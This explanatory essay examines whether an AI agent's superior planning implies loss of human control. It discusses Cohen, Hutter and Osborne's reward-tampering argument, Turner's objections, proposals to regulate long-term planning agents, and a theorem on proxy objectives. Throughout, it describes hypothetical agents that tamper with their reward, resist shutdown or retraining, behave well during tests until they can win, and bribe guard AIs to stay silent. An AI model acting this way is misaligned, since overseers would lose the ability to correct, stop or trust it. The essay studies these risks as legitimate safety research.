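# Does Superior Planning Ability Imply Loss of Human Control Over an AI Agent?

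## The claim and the conditions it depends on

Many arguments that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe rely on the claim that people would find it hard or impossible to control an AI agent that planned much better than they did across many domains. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with little human direction. Writers usually support the claim about control with a comparison to chess. You cannot expect to beat a far better player, and you can predict who will win without foreseeing the winning moves. By analogy, people could not expect to keep control of a far better planner.

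Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on AI risk, wrote in TIME in March 2023 that humanity would lose totally to "an opposed superhuman intelligence". The article called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. He said one valid metaphor was a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a version of a free chess program that no human can match. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and the forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives the program a rating of about 3700, against a human record of 2882. The Elo formula predicts the weaker side's average score per game, counting a draw as half a point, as 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the difference in rating. With d = 818, that is about 0.009, or less than one point in a hundred games. The figure is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly against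 other engines.

Nobody disputes the chess example, but people disagree about how much of it carries over, because the rules of chess settle several questions that are open elsewhere. In chess, the players want opposite results and start with equal pieces, and the weaker player has agreed not to consult a second engine. Yudkowsky's sentence is about an *opposed* intelligence, so he explicitly assumes that the agent and the people want different things.

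### Planning, control and loss of control

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by predicting their consequences and comparing the results against a goal. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar division in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that good predictors converge because there is only one world to predict. Any competent system that watches the sky through a webcam will expect blue, grey or black, and never plaid. Steering also depends on a destination, which can differ between equally skilled agents, such as two generals on opposite sides of a war. Knowing how well an agent plans is therefore not enough to infer its goal. This worries Yudkowsky and Soares, since making a system more capable will not by itself point it at what people want. It also means that superior planning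 ability alone does not make an agent an opponent.

A planning advantage is the amount by which one agent's plans achieve their goals more reliably than another's, given the same resources.

Control is harder to define, and much of the literature on loss of control offers no definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. This excludes faster-than-light travel, which nobody can attain; winning the lottery, which nobody can do reliably; and the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does. In one of the paper's examples, someone wants to keep an office within 2°C of 20°C. The paper's account implies four requirements. The occupants must be able to choose the temperature and later change their minds. A thermostat must repeatedly sense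 the temperature, decide and act. The heating must be strong enough for the coldest day, and the parts of the system must not work against one another.

On this account, control comes in degrees, and any claim about it must specify who has it and at what level. A delivery company can control its delivery times while its drivers have no say over their routes. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, for example when a court receives more AI-generated fake evidence than it can handle.

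The claim about superior planners concerns only control over a particular system. People control a system if they can set goals for it and reliably get them achieved, including by correcting or stopping it. The definition includes correction and stopping because people change their minds and make mistakes, so a system that serves its owners only until they give it a new instruction is not under their control.

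The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. The report distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's attempts to correct or stop it, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions and can no longer judge them or take them back. According to the report, active loss of control requires three factors: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. Planning ability is a capability, so anyone who infers active loss of control from superior planning alone has either left out the other two factors or assumed that they accompany it.

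### Two meanings of "better at planning"

Superior planning ability can mean that an agent reasons better, finding better plans given the same facts and means, or that it succeeds more often in the world with whatever money, allies, access and legal standing it has. People switch between these meanings, which makes the claim sound much stronger.

The LessWrong post *Not all capabilities will be created equal* deliberately uses the worldly sense. It argues that milestones such as "artificial general intelligence" miss the abilities that matter, and proposes watching instead for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are "better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action". Such agents would excel at the skills of leading chief executives, military officers and statesmen, which include predicting people and groups, persuading them, building coalitions, and planning and gathering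 resources over years. They could lack many other abilities, such as solving a Rubik's cube, because they could pay somebody who has them. The post predicts that existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent ruin, will arise no sooner than agents reach human level in this sense, and probably soon afterwards. This risk could be prevented if the agents' goals are compatible with human interests or if people enforce limits on what the agents can do.

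One commenter objected that humanity has surely not lost to a small agent on a laptop that has neither safeguard and hardly any money, and achieves little with what it has. The author replied that such an agent, however well it reasons, is not strategically superhuman unless it has the resources to rival the most capable groups of people. This answers the objection, but it makes the difficulty of control very nearly part of the definition, because an agent counts as superior only if it can outdo the strongest human groups with the means it has. There is then nothing left to prove. The commenter suspected a similar assumption, that an AI with good strategy "would quickly dominate all human efforts".

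Another commenter pointed out that the best human groups get stronger as people gain AI tools, so AI might become arbitrarily powerful and still never surpass them. The author accepted that this was possible but did not put much hope in it, because AI agents could adopt most of the methods that strengthen people, with brain–computer interfaces as one exception.

This is why the definition of planning advantage holds resources equal. It covers only planning ability in the sense of reasoning, and anything else an agent has or lacks is considered separately.

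### Six conditions for active loss of control

Bengio and colleagues' three factors are too coarse for testing cases. Dividing them more finely gives six conditions that must hold before a planning advantage produces active loss of control. One of them involves a handicap (called "odds" in chess), a disadvantage in resources, information or permitted actions that the better planner starts with.

| Condition | What has to hold | An everyday case in which it fails |
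|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The agent's aims conflict with those of its overseers | A taxi driver knows the city far better than the passenger, but the fare is fixed and both want to reach the same address |
| Reach | The agent can act on the things that its overseers' control rests on | A bookkeeper understands the accounts better than the owner does but cannot sign a payment |
| Headroom | Better planning still improves the result in that domain | A chess champion plays noughts and crosses against a careful child, and they draw |
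| Resources | The agent's handicap is small enough for its planning to overcome | A brilliant investor with £100 bids for a house against a dull one with £500,000 |
| No equaliser | People cannot close the gap with tools, rules or other AI systems | A buyer who knows nothing about cars brings a mechanic to the dealer |
| Late detection | People notice too late to respond | A shopkeeper counts the till every evening, so a thieving assistant gets one day's takings |

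Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) leaves no room for improvement beyond correct play. The game is always a draw when both sides play correctly, and a child can learn to do so in an afternoon, so even a planner of unlimited ability could not then beat that child. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) uses the game to argue that room for improvement varies by task and that nobody has measured it where it matters. Grace suggests that forks are already about 95% as good as they can be. Weather forecasting also has little room for improvement, because weather is so chaotic that even a far better forecaster could not see much further ahead. Contests have plenty, in the sense that being slightly better than an opponent is always worth something. Grace guesses that the important domains leave a lot of room.

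Chess has plenty of headroom, and Stockfish has a huge planning advantage of some 800 Elo points, yet humans control it completely and nobody worries about losing that control. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that it steers the board to checkmate whatever its human opponent tries, "short of turning Stockfish off". Stockfish lacks the reach to prevent a shutdown because it searches only over chess moves, which don't affect the power button. There is also no relevant conflict. The user wanted a strong opponent and got one, and the program's goal doesn't concern whether the user closes the window halfway through a game.

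An AI agent can come into conflict with people even if nobody designs it to be hostile. Developers cannot write down everything people want, so they give the agent a proxy objective, a measurable goal that only approximates what people want. A strong planner may find ways to meet that goal that nobody intended. Goals that look harmless can also lead to conflict over resources. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two could still fight over energy if it ran short. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicts that smart AI agents will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control (Fortune, 2025).

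Grace doubts that most goals give an agent reason to take over. She concedes that taking over the universe would help her find romance if it required no effort or resources, but it requires so much of both that the idea is laughable. Much also depends on the horizon, which is how far ahead a plan reaches before anyone can judge its success. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game has no reason to spend that time amassing resources. Hinton's remedy also addresses conflict. He knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother, and he wants developers to build something like maternal care into AI. The example does show that a being can be devoted to another despite a vast planning advantage, but it is weaker as an example of control, since mothers often overrule their babies.

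Reach depends largely on decisions people make when they deploy a system. Bengio and colleagues list the importance of the processes the system is involved in, the channels through which it can affect the world, and the actions it has authority to take. An agent with access to cloud computing might copy itself to new servers, which a customer-service chatbot cannot do. But a system's reach can also grow through other people. In TIME, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI with only an internet connection that emails DNA sequences to laboratories, which make the proteins to order.

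Grace thinks the argument for catastrophe overrates intelligence compared with money, allies, social standing and trust. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century. These comparisons are with individuals, though, and she allows that a set of AI systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could take over. Handicaps also matter less when the less skilled side makes predictable mistakes. Chess engines that start with missing pieces can still beat strong players, partly through opponent modelling, which means predicting the particular mistakes an opponent will make and planning around them.

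The case for an equaliser rests on comparing an AI agent with people who have AI tools, rather than with people who have none. Grace notes that an agent that made pictures in late 2022 would have been far faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of 2022 with an image generator. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, takes the idea further in an interview that *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses. He expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant at least as smart as any hostile AI, and he expects the assistant to block the hostile AI's attempts at persuasion as a spam filter blocks junk mail. That works only if the assistants are themselves under control. A person who has to consult a tool is also slower than an agent with the same ability built in. Grace expects that delay to matter in fast-moving situations but not much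 in large, one-off decisions.

Of the conditions, late detection is the one whose stakes differ most from everyday life. A shopkeeper who finds an empty till has lost some money and can learn from the mistake. Yudkowsky thinks a mistake with a superhuman system would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Others disagree because they expect early failures to be small and visible. How AI agents behaved in tests in 2025 and 2026 is relevant to this disagreement.

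The best case for the claim rests on the fact that the six conditions are not independent, because a superior planner can act to bring some of them about. It can gain reach by persuading somebody who has access, earn or steal resources, interfere with the tools that people rely on, and prefer actions that its overseers will not notice. To illustrate, if each condition independently had an 80% chance of holding, all six would hold together only about 26% of the time. If conflict and headroom each had an 80% chance, and a large enough planning advantage then secured the other four, the chance of all six would rise to 64%. Against this, persuasion requires contact with a person, theft requires some access, and every attempt risks discovery while the agent is still weak. The two sides probably disagree mainly about how far an agent can use planning to secure those four conditions from a restricted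 starting position.

### Losing control without a conflict

People might also lose control to a superior planner that never resists them. Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out this version in 2024, in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*. AI Impacts is a research project that collects arguments about AI risk and the objections to them. The argument has five steps:

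1. AI systems become much more competent than people at making decisions.
2. People therefore give them most decisions, wherever competence matters.
3. The systems also take decisions that nobody meant to give them, because their skill lets them manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people lose control of the future.
5. A future outside human control will be bad by human values.

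An AI could be superior by being cheaper or faster, even if the quality of its thought is no better. In driving, for example, human control may soon be a disadvantage and a rarity. The manipulation in step 3 belongs to active loss of control, but the argument also works without it. It then requires no conflict and no struggle for reach or resources, because people hand over both. Headroom for improvement still matters, since nobody gains by delegating a task they already do perfectly.

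A key counterargument from AI Impacts is that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to themselves, even when it makes many "decisions" in carrying out their will. A navigation app chooses every turn, and the driver still arrives where she meant to go. In Chin and colleagues' terms, she set the goal and got it. The objection is to step 4, which equates making the decisions with having control. Grace made the related point in 2022 that control is not zero-sum, so the software can gain control without the owner losing any.

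The driver, though, can see whether she has arrived, and she can switch the app off and read the road signs. The counterargument depends on those two abilities, and both can fade. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by about 6% three months after they began working with it. The drop is modest and concerns only one skill, but the doctors would need that skill to take the task back.

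Judging results can be harder still. AI Impacts quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Interviews, work trials and references will not tell him which applicants have his interests at heart and which are only good at pretending to. Economists would call the boy the principal, who delegates a task, and the manager the agent, who carries it out and usually knows more. The boy is worse off than the driver because he cannot recognise a good result. If he hires a schemer, their interests will also conflict, so a passive loss of control can become an active one.

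Evidence can help resolve most of the disagreement about these questions. Koçak and colleagues used language models to break interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but seldom about current facts. For instance, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the present state of the technology, but they disagree about matters such as how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

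Premises like these are easier to examine one at a time, in settings where someone has worked out the mathematics or recorded the results. The ten cases that follow come from formal theory, board games, firms, financial markets, electricity grids, chemistry and the recent conduct of AI agents. The discussion of each case starts with its rules and numbers, then covers which of the six conditions the case supports, which it weakens, and where it stops resembling people trying to control an AI agent.

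## An advanced planner and its own reward: the argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and feedback. A program called the agent takes actions and receives observations of its surroundings, along with a number called the reward. It learns how its actions affect later rewards and picks the actions it predicts will bring the most reward. Developers use the method when they want a system to pursue a long-term goal rather than imitate a person.

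People use reward to tell an agent what they want. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent may confuse the reward with what it refers to. When people send a large reward because something about the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can prove it wrong. Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, explained the reasoning and its six assumptions in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

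### A box that measures how good the world is

Cohen's example avoids most of the difficulty of saying what people want by assuming a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly reports how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

Two models of the world explain everything the agent has seen so far. In the "distal" model, the reward equals the number on the box. In the "proximal" model, it equals the number the camera reads. The two numbers are identical as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, so past data cannot favour either model. An agent that acts on the distal model will try to improve the world, while one that acts on the proximal model could do just as well by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens.

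The agent can also use the sheet of paper to test the two models. If it writes a different number on the paper and holds it up to the camera, the models predict different rewards. The reward then matches the number on the paper, because the computer processes whatever the camera sends, and this refutes the distal model.

One interviewer asked why developers couldn't teach the agent beforehand that the paper does not count. Cohen replied that they would need a way to mark those rewards as wrong, such as a button. The proximal model would still fit the agent's observations with an exception added: the reward is what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. Enough exceptions might make the model so complicated that the agent never considers it, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether that could work.

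The problem arises even though the box measures exactly what people care about, so choosing a better goal would not fix it. The theorem in the next case, by contrast, depends on the goal being imperfect.

### The six assumptions

A rough inequality shows when the test is worth making. Suppose the agent expects N more rewards and gives the proximal model a probability q. If that model is true, knowing it would raise each reward by g. A test that costs c rewards then pays if

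q × N × g > c

With q = 0.1, N = 1,000,000 and g = 0.4, the expected gain is 40,000 rewards, so the agent should test even if it loses a thousand rewards by doing so. In Cohen's contrasting case, one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and only the next five rewards matter, so the agent could gain at most about five billionths of a reward by testing. The second, third and fourth assumptions each concern a part of this inequality.

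1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds working out what scores points. The assumption fails for an agent with one narrow task that it can do without ever working out its goal.

2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information, so it acts on something like the inequality. Designers can make this false on purpose. Cohen has worked on a pessimistic agent that keeps many plausible models of the world and judges each course of action by the model that predicts the worst result. Such an agent avoids doing anything radically new. He doubts that ordinary progress would produce one by accident.

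3. The agent has no strong initial bias towards the distal model, so q is not negligible. A chess program probably has such a bias. "Reward comes from winning at chess" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving planet Earth and a computer that simulates a chess game. But an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers needs little extra complexity to represent the proximal model.

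4. Testing is cheap, so c is small compared with what the agent could gain. This fails for a program that can only move chess pieces, because it can hardly design an experiment. It also fails for a "myopic" agent, one that counts only its next few rewards, because N is then small and any test uses up much of the time it cares about.

5. If the agent has a rich enough set of possible actions, some sequence of them would probably let it take over the world. This is false if people restrict the actions so tightly that they can show no sequence has the necessary effect.

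6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal agent in a game, if winning is possible. This is false if something other than skill decides the game, or if the better player cannot discover the winning moves.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent will run the test and adopt something like the proximal model. On its own, that would only make the agent useless, because it would keep a piece of paper in front of its camera. The last two assumptions are needed to conclude that it is dangerous.

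### How a planning advantage becomes loss of control

If the agent just held up the paper, somebody would notice and switch it off, and the rewards would stop. Cohen concludes that the best plan for long-run reward includes making sure that nobody can interfere. The agent would also guard against rarer threats, such as comets. He imagines it raising its chance of keeping maximal reward for a million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If it received one reward a day and would lose all of them if it failed, this tiny improvement would gain it about 330 rewards on average. Using energy does not reduce the agent's reward unless somebody has found a way to build in that penalty.

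People need some of the same energy as the agent. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an outcome in which the agent outcompetes people for resources and leaves them no energy to grow food. The agent does this because more energy can always make its reward a little safer, not because it is hostile to people.

The argument so far concerns what the agent would do if it could. Only the sixth assumption implies that it would succeed. Cohen said on the Hear This Idea podcast that this assumption seemed "pretty clear" to him. It is clear for chess, but both halves of the assumption are harder to define precisely in a contest over control of the world.

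"Sufficiently advanced" does not specify a level of ability, so if an agent lost, a defender of the argument could always reply that it had not been advanced enough. The definition of "strategically superhuman" agents has the same problem. Cohen accepts that the necessary level might be well above human ability and that reaching it could take another 80 years, though he thinks it is unlikely to take that long.

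"If winning is possible" could mean that winning moves exist or that the agent can find them from what it knows or can learn. The assumption requires the second meaning. Suppose a safe has a six-digit code and locks permanently after three wrong attempts. One of the million codes opens it, but without further information, even a perfect planner has only three chances in a million. A defender would answer that a clever thief watches the owner type the code or talks him into revealing it. This is a good answer if the thief can see the owner or speak to him. Whether the sixth assumption holds therefore depends on which actions people have left open to the agent, which is the subject of the fifth.

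One objection is that people could keep control through the agent's power supply and the accounts and machines they let it use. Cohen's general answer is that people will probably fail to stop something smarter than themselves, but he has also proposed an arrangement in which he thinks they would succeed. A human operator and the agent share a sealed enclosure. The agent can only display text, sensors end the session if information might leak out, and the agent counts only the rewards it receives before the operator leaves. It might still flatter or mislead the operator to get a higher reward, but it gains no reward from what happens outside afterwards. Cohen thinks engineers could probably make such an enclosure secure against an agent of any ability.

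So he agrees with his critics that people can make winning impossible. They disagree about whether developers will accept an agent when everything useful it produces must pass through one person's understanding. Short horizons also have a loophole, because an agent that counts rewards until a timer rings might stop the timer. A safe limit therefore depends on how long the agent would need to tamper with the timer, which could be much less time than it would need to seize power.

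People might also use other AI systems as guards, as Yann LeCun hopes. Cohen answers that guards no more capable than people would make little difference. More capable guards that plan for long-run reward would meet the first four assumptions themselves. The strongest agent could offer to run a program that secures maximal reward for all of them if they raise no alarm, and Cohen sees no reason for them to refuse. Two equally strong agents could share the world, because one comet defence protects both. Developers might train one agent specifically to thwart another, but Cohen thinks this would be unstable. He compares it to two people shooting basketballs from opposite sides of a court while everyone hopes the balls collide above the basket every time.

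This is a strong objection to using guards of the same kind as the agent they watch. But a guard that maximizes only its next few rewards would gain little from a promise about the next million years, and an offer of reward cannot bribe a system that doesn't pursue reward. Even a guard that plans for the long term would have to believe that the agent would keep its promise for the bribe to work.

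Cohen, Hutter and Osborne give reasons for three of the six conditions for active loss of control. They derive a conflict over energy, explain why some equalisers would fail, and predict late detection, because an agent that cannot yet win does best by behaving well. They assume the other three conditions. Their fifth assumption is reach, and their sixth presupposes that there is enough headroom and that skill can overcome whatever handicap the agent starts with.

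### Do trained systems pursue reward?

The argument concerns an idealised agent, which real systems may not resemble. Alex Turner makes this objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In his view, reward is a training signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it, and it does not give a system a goal.

Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's computations concern rubbish, so the reward strengthens those computations. Later the robot learns how the button works and considers pressing it. Doing so would make it a robot that presses buttons and neglects rubbish, which is a bad result by its current goals. Turner also rejects the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people don't organise their lives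 around that. If the robot gets a reward exactly when the rubbish reaches the bin, training selects just as strongly for clearing rubbish as for seeking reward.

Cohen replied in the interview by suggesting that we drop the word "reward" and refer instead to any observation that an agent treats as evidence about its goal. An agent facing a new video game has to watch the score, and a chat assistant has to notice when the user is satisfied. These observations reach the agent through a physical channel that it can interfere with. He also finds it hard to believe that a system could collect far more reward than any person without trying to. As for evolution, he considers it a slow and crude optimiser that has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world could test a system on situations that have never occurred.

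The two positions are closer than they look. Turner later restricted his essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly, without having it plan with a learned model of the world. He agrees that AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly maximises reward, would kill everyone and then secure its reward forever, but he denies that real training leads towards anything like it. Cohen agrees that a chess program would care only about chess. Others disagree about which algorithms have reward as their target. A forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, reports that the pseudonymous writer Gwern thinks a broad range of them do, and it asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter.

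In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner distinguishes pursuing the reward signal itself from "specification gaming", which is finding an unintended way to complete a task, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers. Models often game specifications, but he doesn't regard this as evidence that they pursue reward. He does consider reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about it.

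Turner's objection succeeds against anyone who infers that an agent will seek reward merely because it was trained with reinforcement learning. It is weaker against Cohen's main case, an agent that must keep learning its goal from feedback while it works. It also does not remove every source of conflict. Turner quotes the researcher Quintin Pope as saying that an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values. A robot devoted to clearing rubbish could resist retraining for that reason, leaving its owners unable to correct it.

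### A ban on agents that nobody can test

Two years later, Cohen and four co-authors, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, turned the argument into a proposal for regulation. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, extends the concern from reinforcement learning to "long-term planning agents" in general, meaning systems that can plan over long periods. The proposal applies to those that could do so far more effectively than people. Cohen and his co-authors argue that such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control if it gets the chance.

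They do not think safety tests can show that a sufficiently capable agent is safe. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen then worked, explains why. To learn whether an agent would escape human control, testers must give it an opportunity to do so. A test with a real opportunity could itself cause the disaster, but if the opportunity is fake, an agent that recognises this can behave well and pass.

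The argument is persuasive for an agent that can reliably tell real opportunities from fake ones. Less capable agents might misjudge their chances, misbehave and get caught, which would warn people of the danger. Cohen expects few such warnings, since misbehaviour is a poor strategy for an agent that people can still switch off. But an agent may become able to misbehave before it can recognise how weak it is. The later case on AI agents in tests is directly relevant here.

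Cohen, Kolt and colleagues mainly recommend that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs". They also want strict controls on the resources needed to build them. Regulators would treat a system as dangerously capable if its developers had trained it with enough resources that it might have dangerous abilities, even if nobody had demonstrated them. To support the ban, they propose mandatory reporting and controls on production.

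Cohen was still presenting the case in December 2024, at a seminar of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) reviews rules that use a similar measure but are much less strict. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider may still build such a model but has duties such as supplying technical documentation. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also relied on training computation, but President Trump later repealed it.

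### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM, agrees that nobody should build the agents described in the Science article, but he objects to using training computation as the measure of their abilities. A common estimate of training computation multiplies a model's size by the amount of training data and then by six, which gives roughly 4 × 10²⁵ operations for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. This estimate predicts the abilities of ordinary language models fairly well. But an agent can also gain planning ability from computation it performs after training, for example by searching through many possible plans before it acts. A limit on training computation would miss this gain, and a limit on later computation would be hard to apply because agents can store results, share them and learn from them.

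Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take before a person has to step in. Developers would first exclude any action that is dangerous in itself. If experience showed that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carried very low risk, regulators would allow sequences of T. Regulators could count only actions that affect the outside world, such as sending a command to another program, and ignore internal reasoning steps. Developers would submit the list of permitted actions, the limit, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. After reaching the limit, the agent would have to stop or continue under careful human supervision.

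This rule is appealing because it limits an agent's reach without requiring anyone to understand the agent's goals. Its weak point is the evidence. Even with only ten permitted actions, there are 10²⁰ sequences of length twenty, so regulators could examine only a tiny fraction of them. An agent that behaves well until it can win would also have a spotless record at T − 1. Osogami presents the rule as a starting point and leaves open how to make agents halt reliably.

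Osogami's limit also differs from Cohen's short horizon. A myopic agent ignores rewards beyond its horizon, while an agent limited to T actions may still have a goal that reaches far beyond them. It could use its last permitted action to start another program that continues to pursue the goal. Osogami would count the connected actions of cooperating agents together, which covers this case if the agents report what they do, but he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

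### Prediction without a goal

Both proposals try to restrain agents, but Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, would rather develop powerful AI that is not an agent. They accept the 2022 conclusion that an agent's best strategy for maximising reward, where feasible, is to tamper with the reward and preserve itself. They note that one developer has already seen a model try unsuccessfully to tamper in this way.

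Their alternative, "Scientist AI", has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other answers questions by estimating probabilities from those theories. Its training objective has a single best solution and does not depend on the system's effects on the world. They therefore expect more computing power to make Scientist AI more accurate and safer, whereas they expect agents to become more dangerous as they become more capable.

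Even a system that only answers questions can influence events. A forecast that a candidate will win an election, for example, may help that candidate win. To avoid rewarding such influence, the proposal is to have the system make predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect. The system is meant to help scientists with their research, including research on how to build more capable AI safely. It could also check the actions of AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the risk was too high. Cohen's argument about bribing the guards would not apply, because the system has no reward to protect.

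The design removes conflict while keeping much of the knowledge that makes a good planner. It separates prediction from steering, as Yudkowsky and Soares do in their account of intelligence. That separation may be easy to undo in practice. Someone could ask the system how likely each of a thousand actions is to achieve a goal, carry out the best one, and repeat. A short program could replace the person, and the program and the system together would be an agent. The proposal includes safeguards against agency emerging inside the system, but those would not stop an outsider with a copy from adding such a program.

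## A theorem on capable agents with imperfect objectives

Cohen's argument applies even to an agent whose reward perfectly measures how good the world is, but real agents pursue proxy objectives. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a lower bound on how much information about people's wishes a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely pursue it. They argue that nobody could supply that much information in practice.

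The result covers consequentialist objectives, which judge only outcomes. They are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. A designer could instead judge the agent's actions, for example by training it to imitate people.

### Outcomes, policies and bits

An outcome is a complete description of what happens. For an agent that maintains a company's software, it would be the entire future record of requests, data and test logs. A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation it might meet, and the environment determines how likely each policy is to produce each outcome. The true reward assigns every outcome a value between −1 and 1 according to the designer's preferences, and the proxy assigns it a score that may differ from that value.

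The agent knows the environment perfectly and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score, so its planning advantage is about as large as possible.

Marklund and colleagues measure in bits how much the proxy reveals about the true reward. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a designer picks the better outcome from each of a thousand randomly chosen pairs, the choices contain at most a thousand bits about the designer's preferences, and the agent cannot extract more than that however it processes them.

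### What counts as a catastrophe

An agent can fall short of the best possible result and still be useful, so Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines.

The starting value (the paper calls it "contemporary value") is the best average result of a policy chosen without knowing the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there. It would achieve nothing but do little damage, so the world would stay about as good as it was.

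The arbitrary-goal value ("primordial value") is what people get when a supremely capable agent pursues a goal unrelated to anything they want. For example, a capable robot might try to maximise the score that an untrained network gives to camera images. It would rearrange the world to produce high-scoring images, and little that people care about would survive. Marklund and colleagues expect this value to be close to zero and the starting value to be well above it. They place a safety threshold between the two and call any average result below it catastrophic.

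This definition assumes part of what a sceptic would question, namely that skilled pursuit of an arbitrary goal is terrible. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy called their earlier choice "problematic" for a similar reason and replaced both baselines. The upper baseline is now the value people get if they deploy no agent, and the lower is the value of a course of events that is simple to describe and unrelated to human preferences.

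They illustrate this with Minecraft, a computer game about building with blocks. If a player has spent years building a city, the lower baseline might be a world of random blocks or empty air. The player would lose the city but avoid the worst case, which for someone afraid of spiders might be a city of giant spider-shaped buildings. In a small mathematical example, the upper baseline is about 7.8 and the lower one is 0, so an agent that achieved 3.9 would have undone half of the benefit. The change should matter little for the theorem, because under its conditions any goal unrelated to human preferences leads to an outcome of average value.

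### The main theorem

Let V be the safety threshold. Under two conditions, the agent's average result can reach V only if

bits conveyed by the proxy ≥ (1/a) × D

Here a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about one particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments and taken for the most attainable outcome. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

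D = V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))

The number v is the arbitrary-goal value plus half the standard deviation of the results of pursuing an arbitrary goal. If the proxy conveys fewer bits than the bound, the average result is catastrophic.

One condition is that the true values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. The other is that the designer's preferences are independent of what is attainable. This can't be exactly right. Marklund and colleagues note in the later paper that people want oxygen because they evolved on a planet that has it.

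D grows with the number of bits needed to identify one good outcome. The factor 1/a accounts for the possibility that the agent cannot bring that outcome about. Suppose a traveller sends written instructions to someone who will book a seat, and each seat has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being free. Naming one good seat is easy, but the instructions would have to list about a thousand before the traveller could expect one to be free.

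The bound depends heavily on the values of V, v and a. With V = 0.5 and v = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a billion, the proxy must convey at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is less than many film files. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for a software agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes. For D to be that large, good outcomes must be extremely rare among possible outcomes. This is plausible if an outcome includes every character in a log, since nearly all random strings are gibberish, but people don't care about most of those characters.

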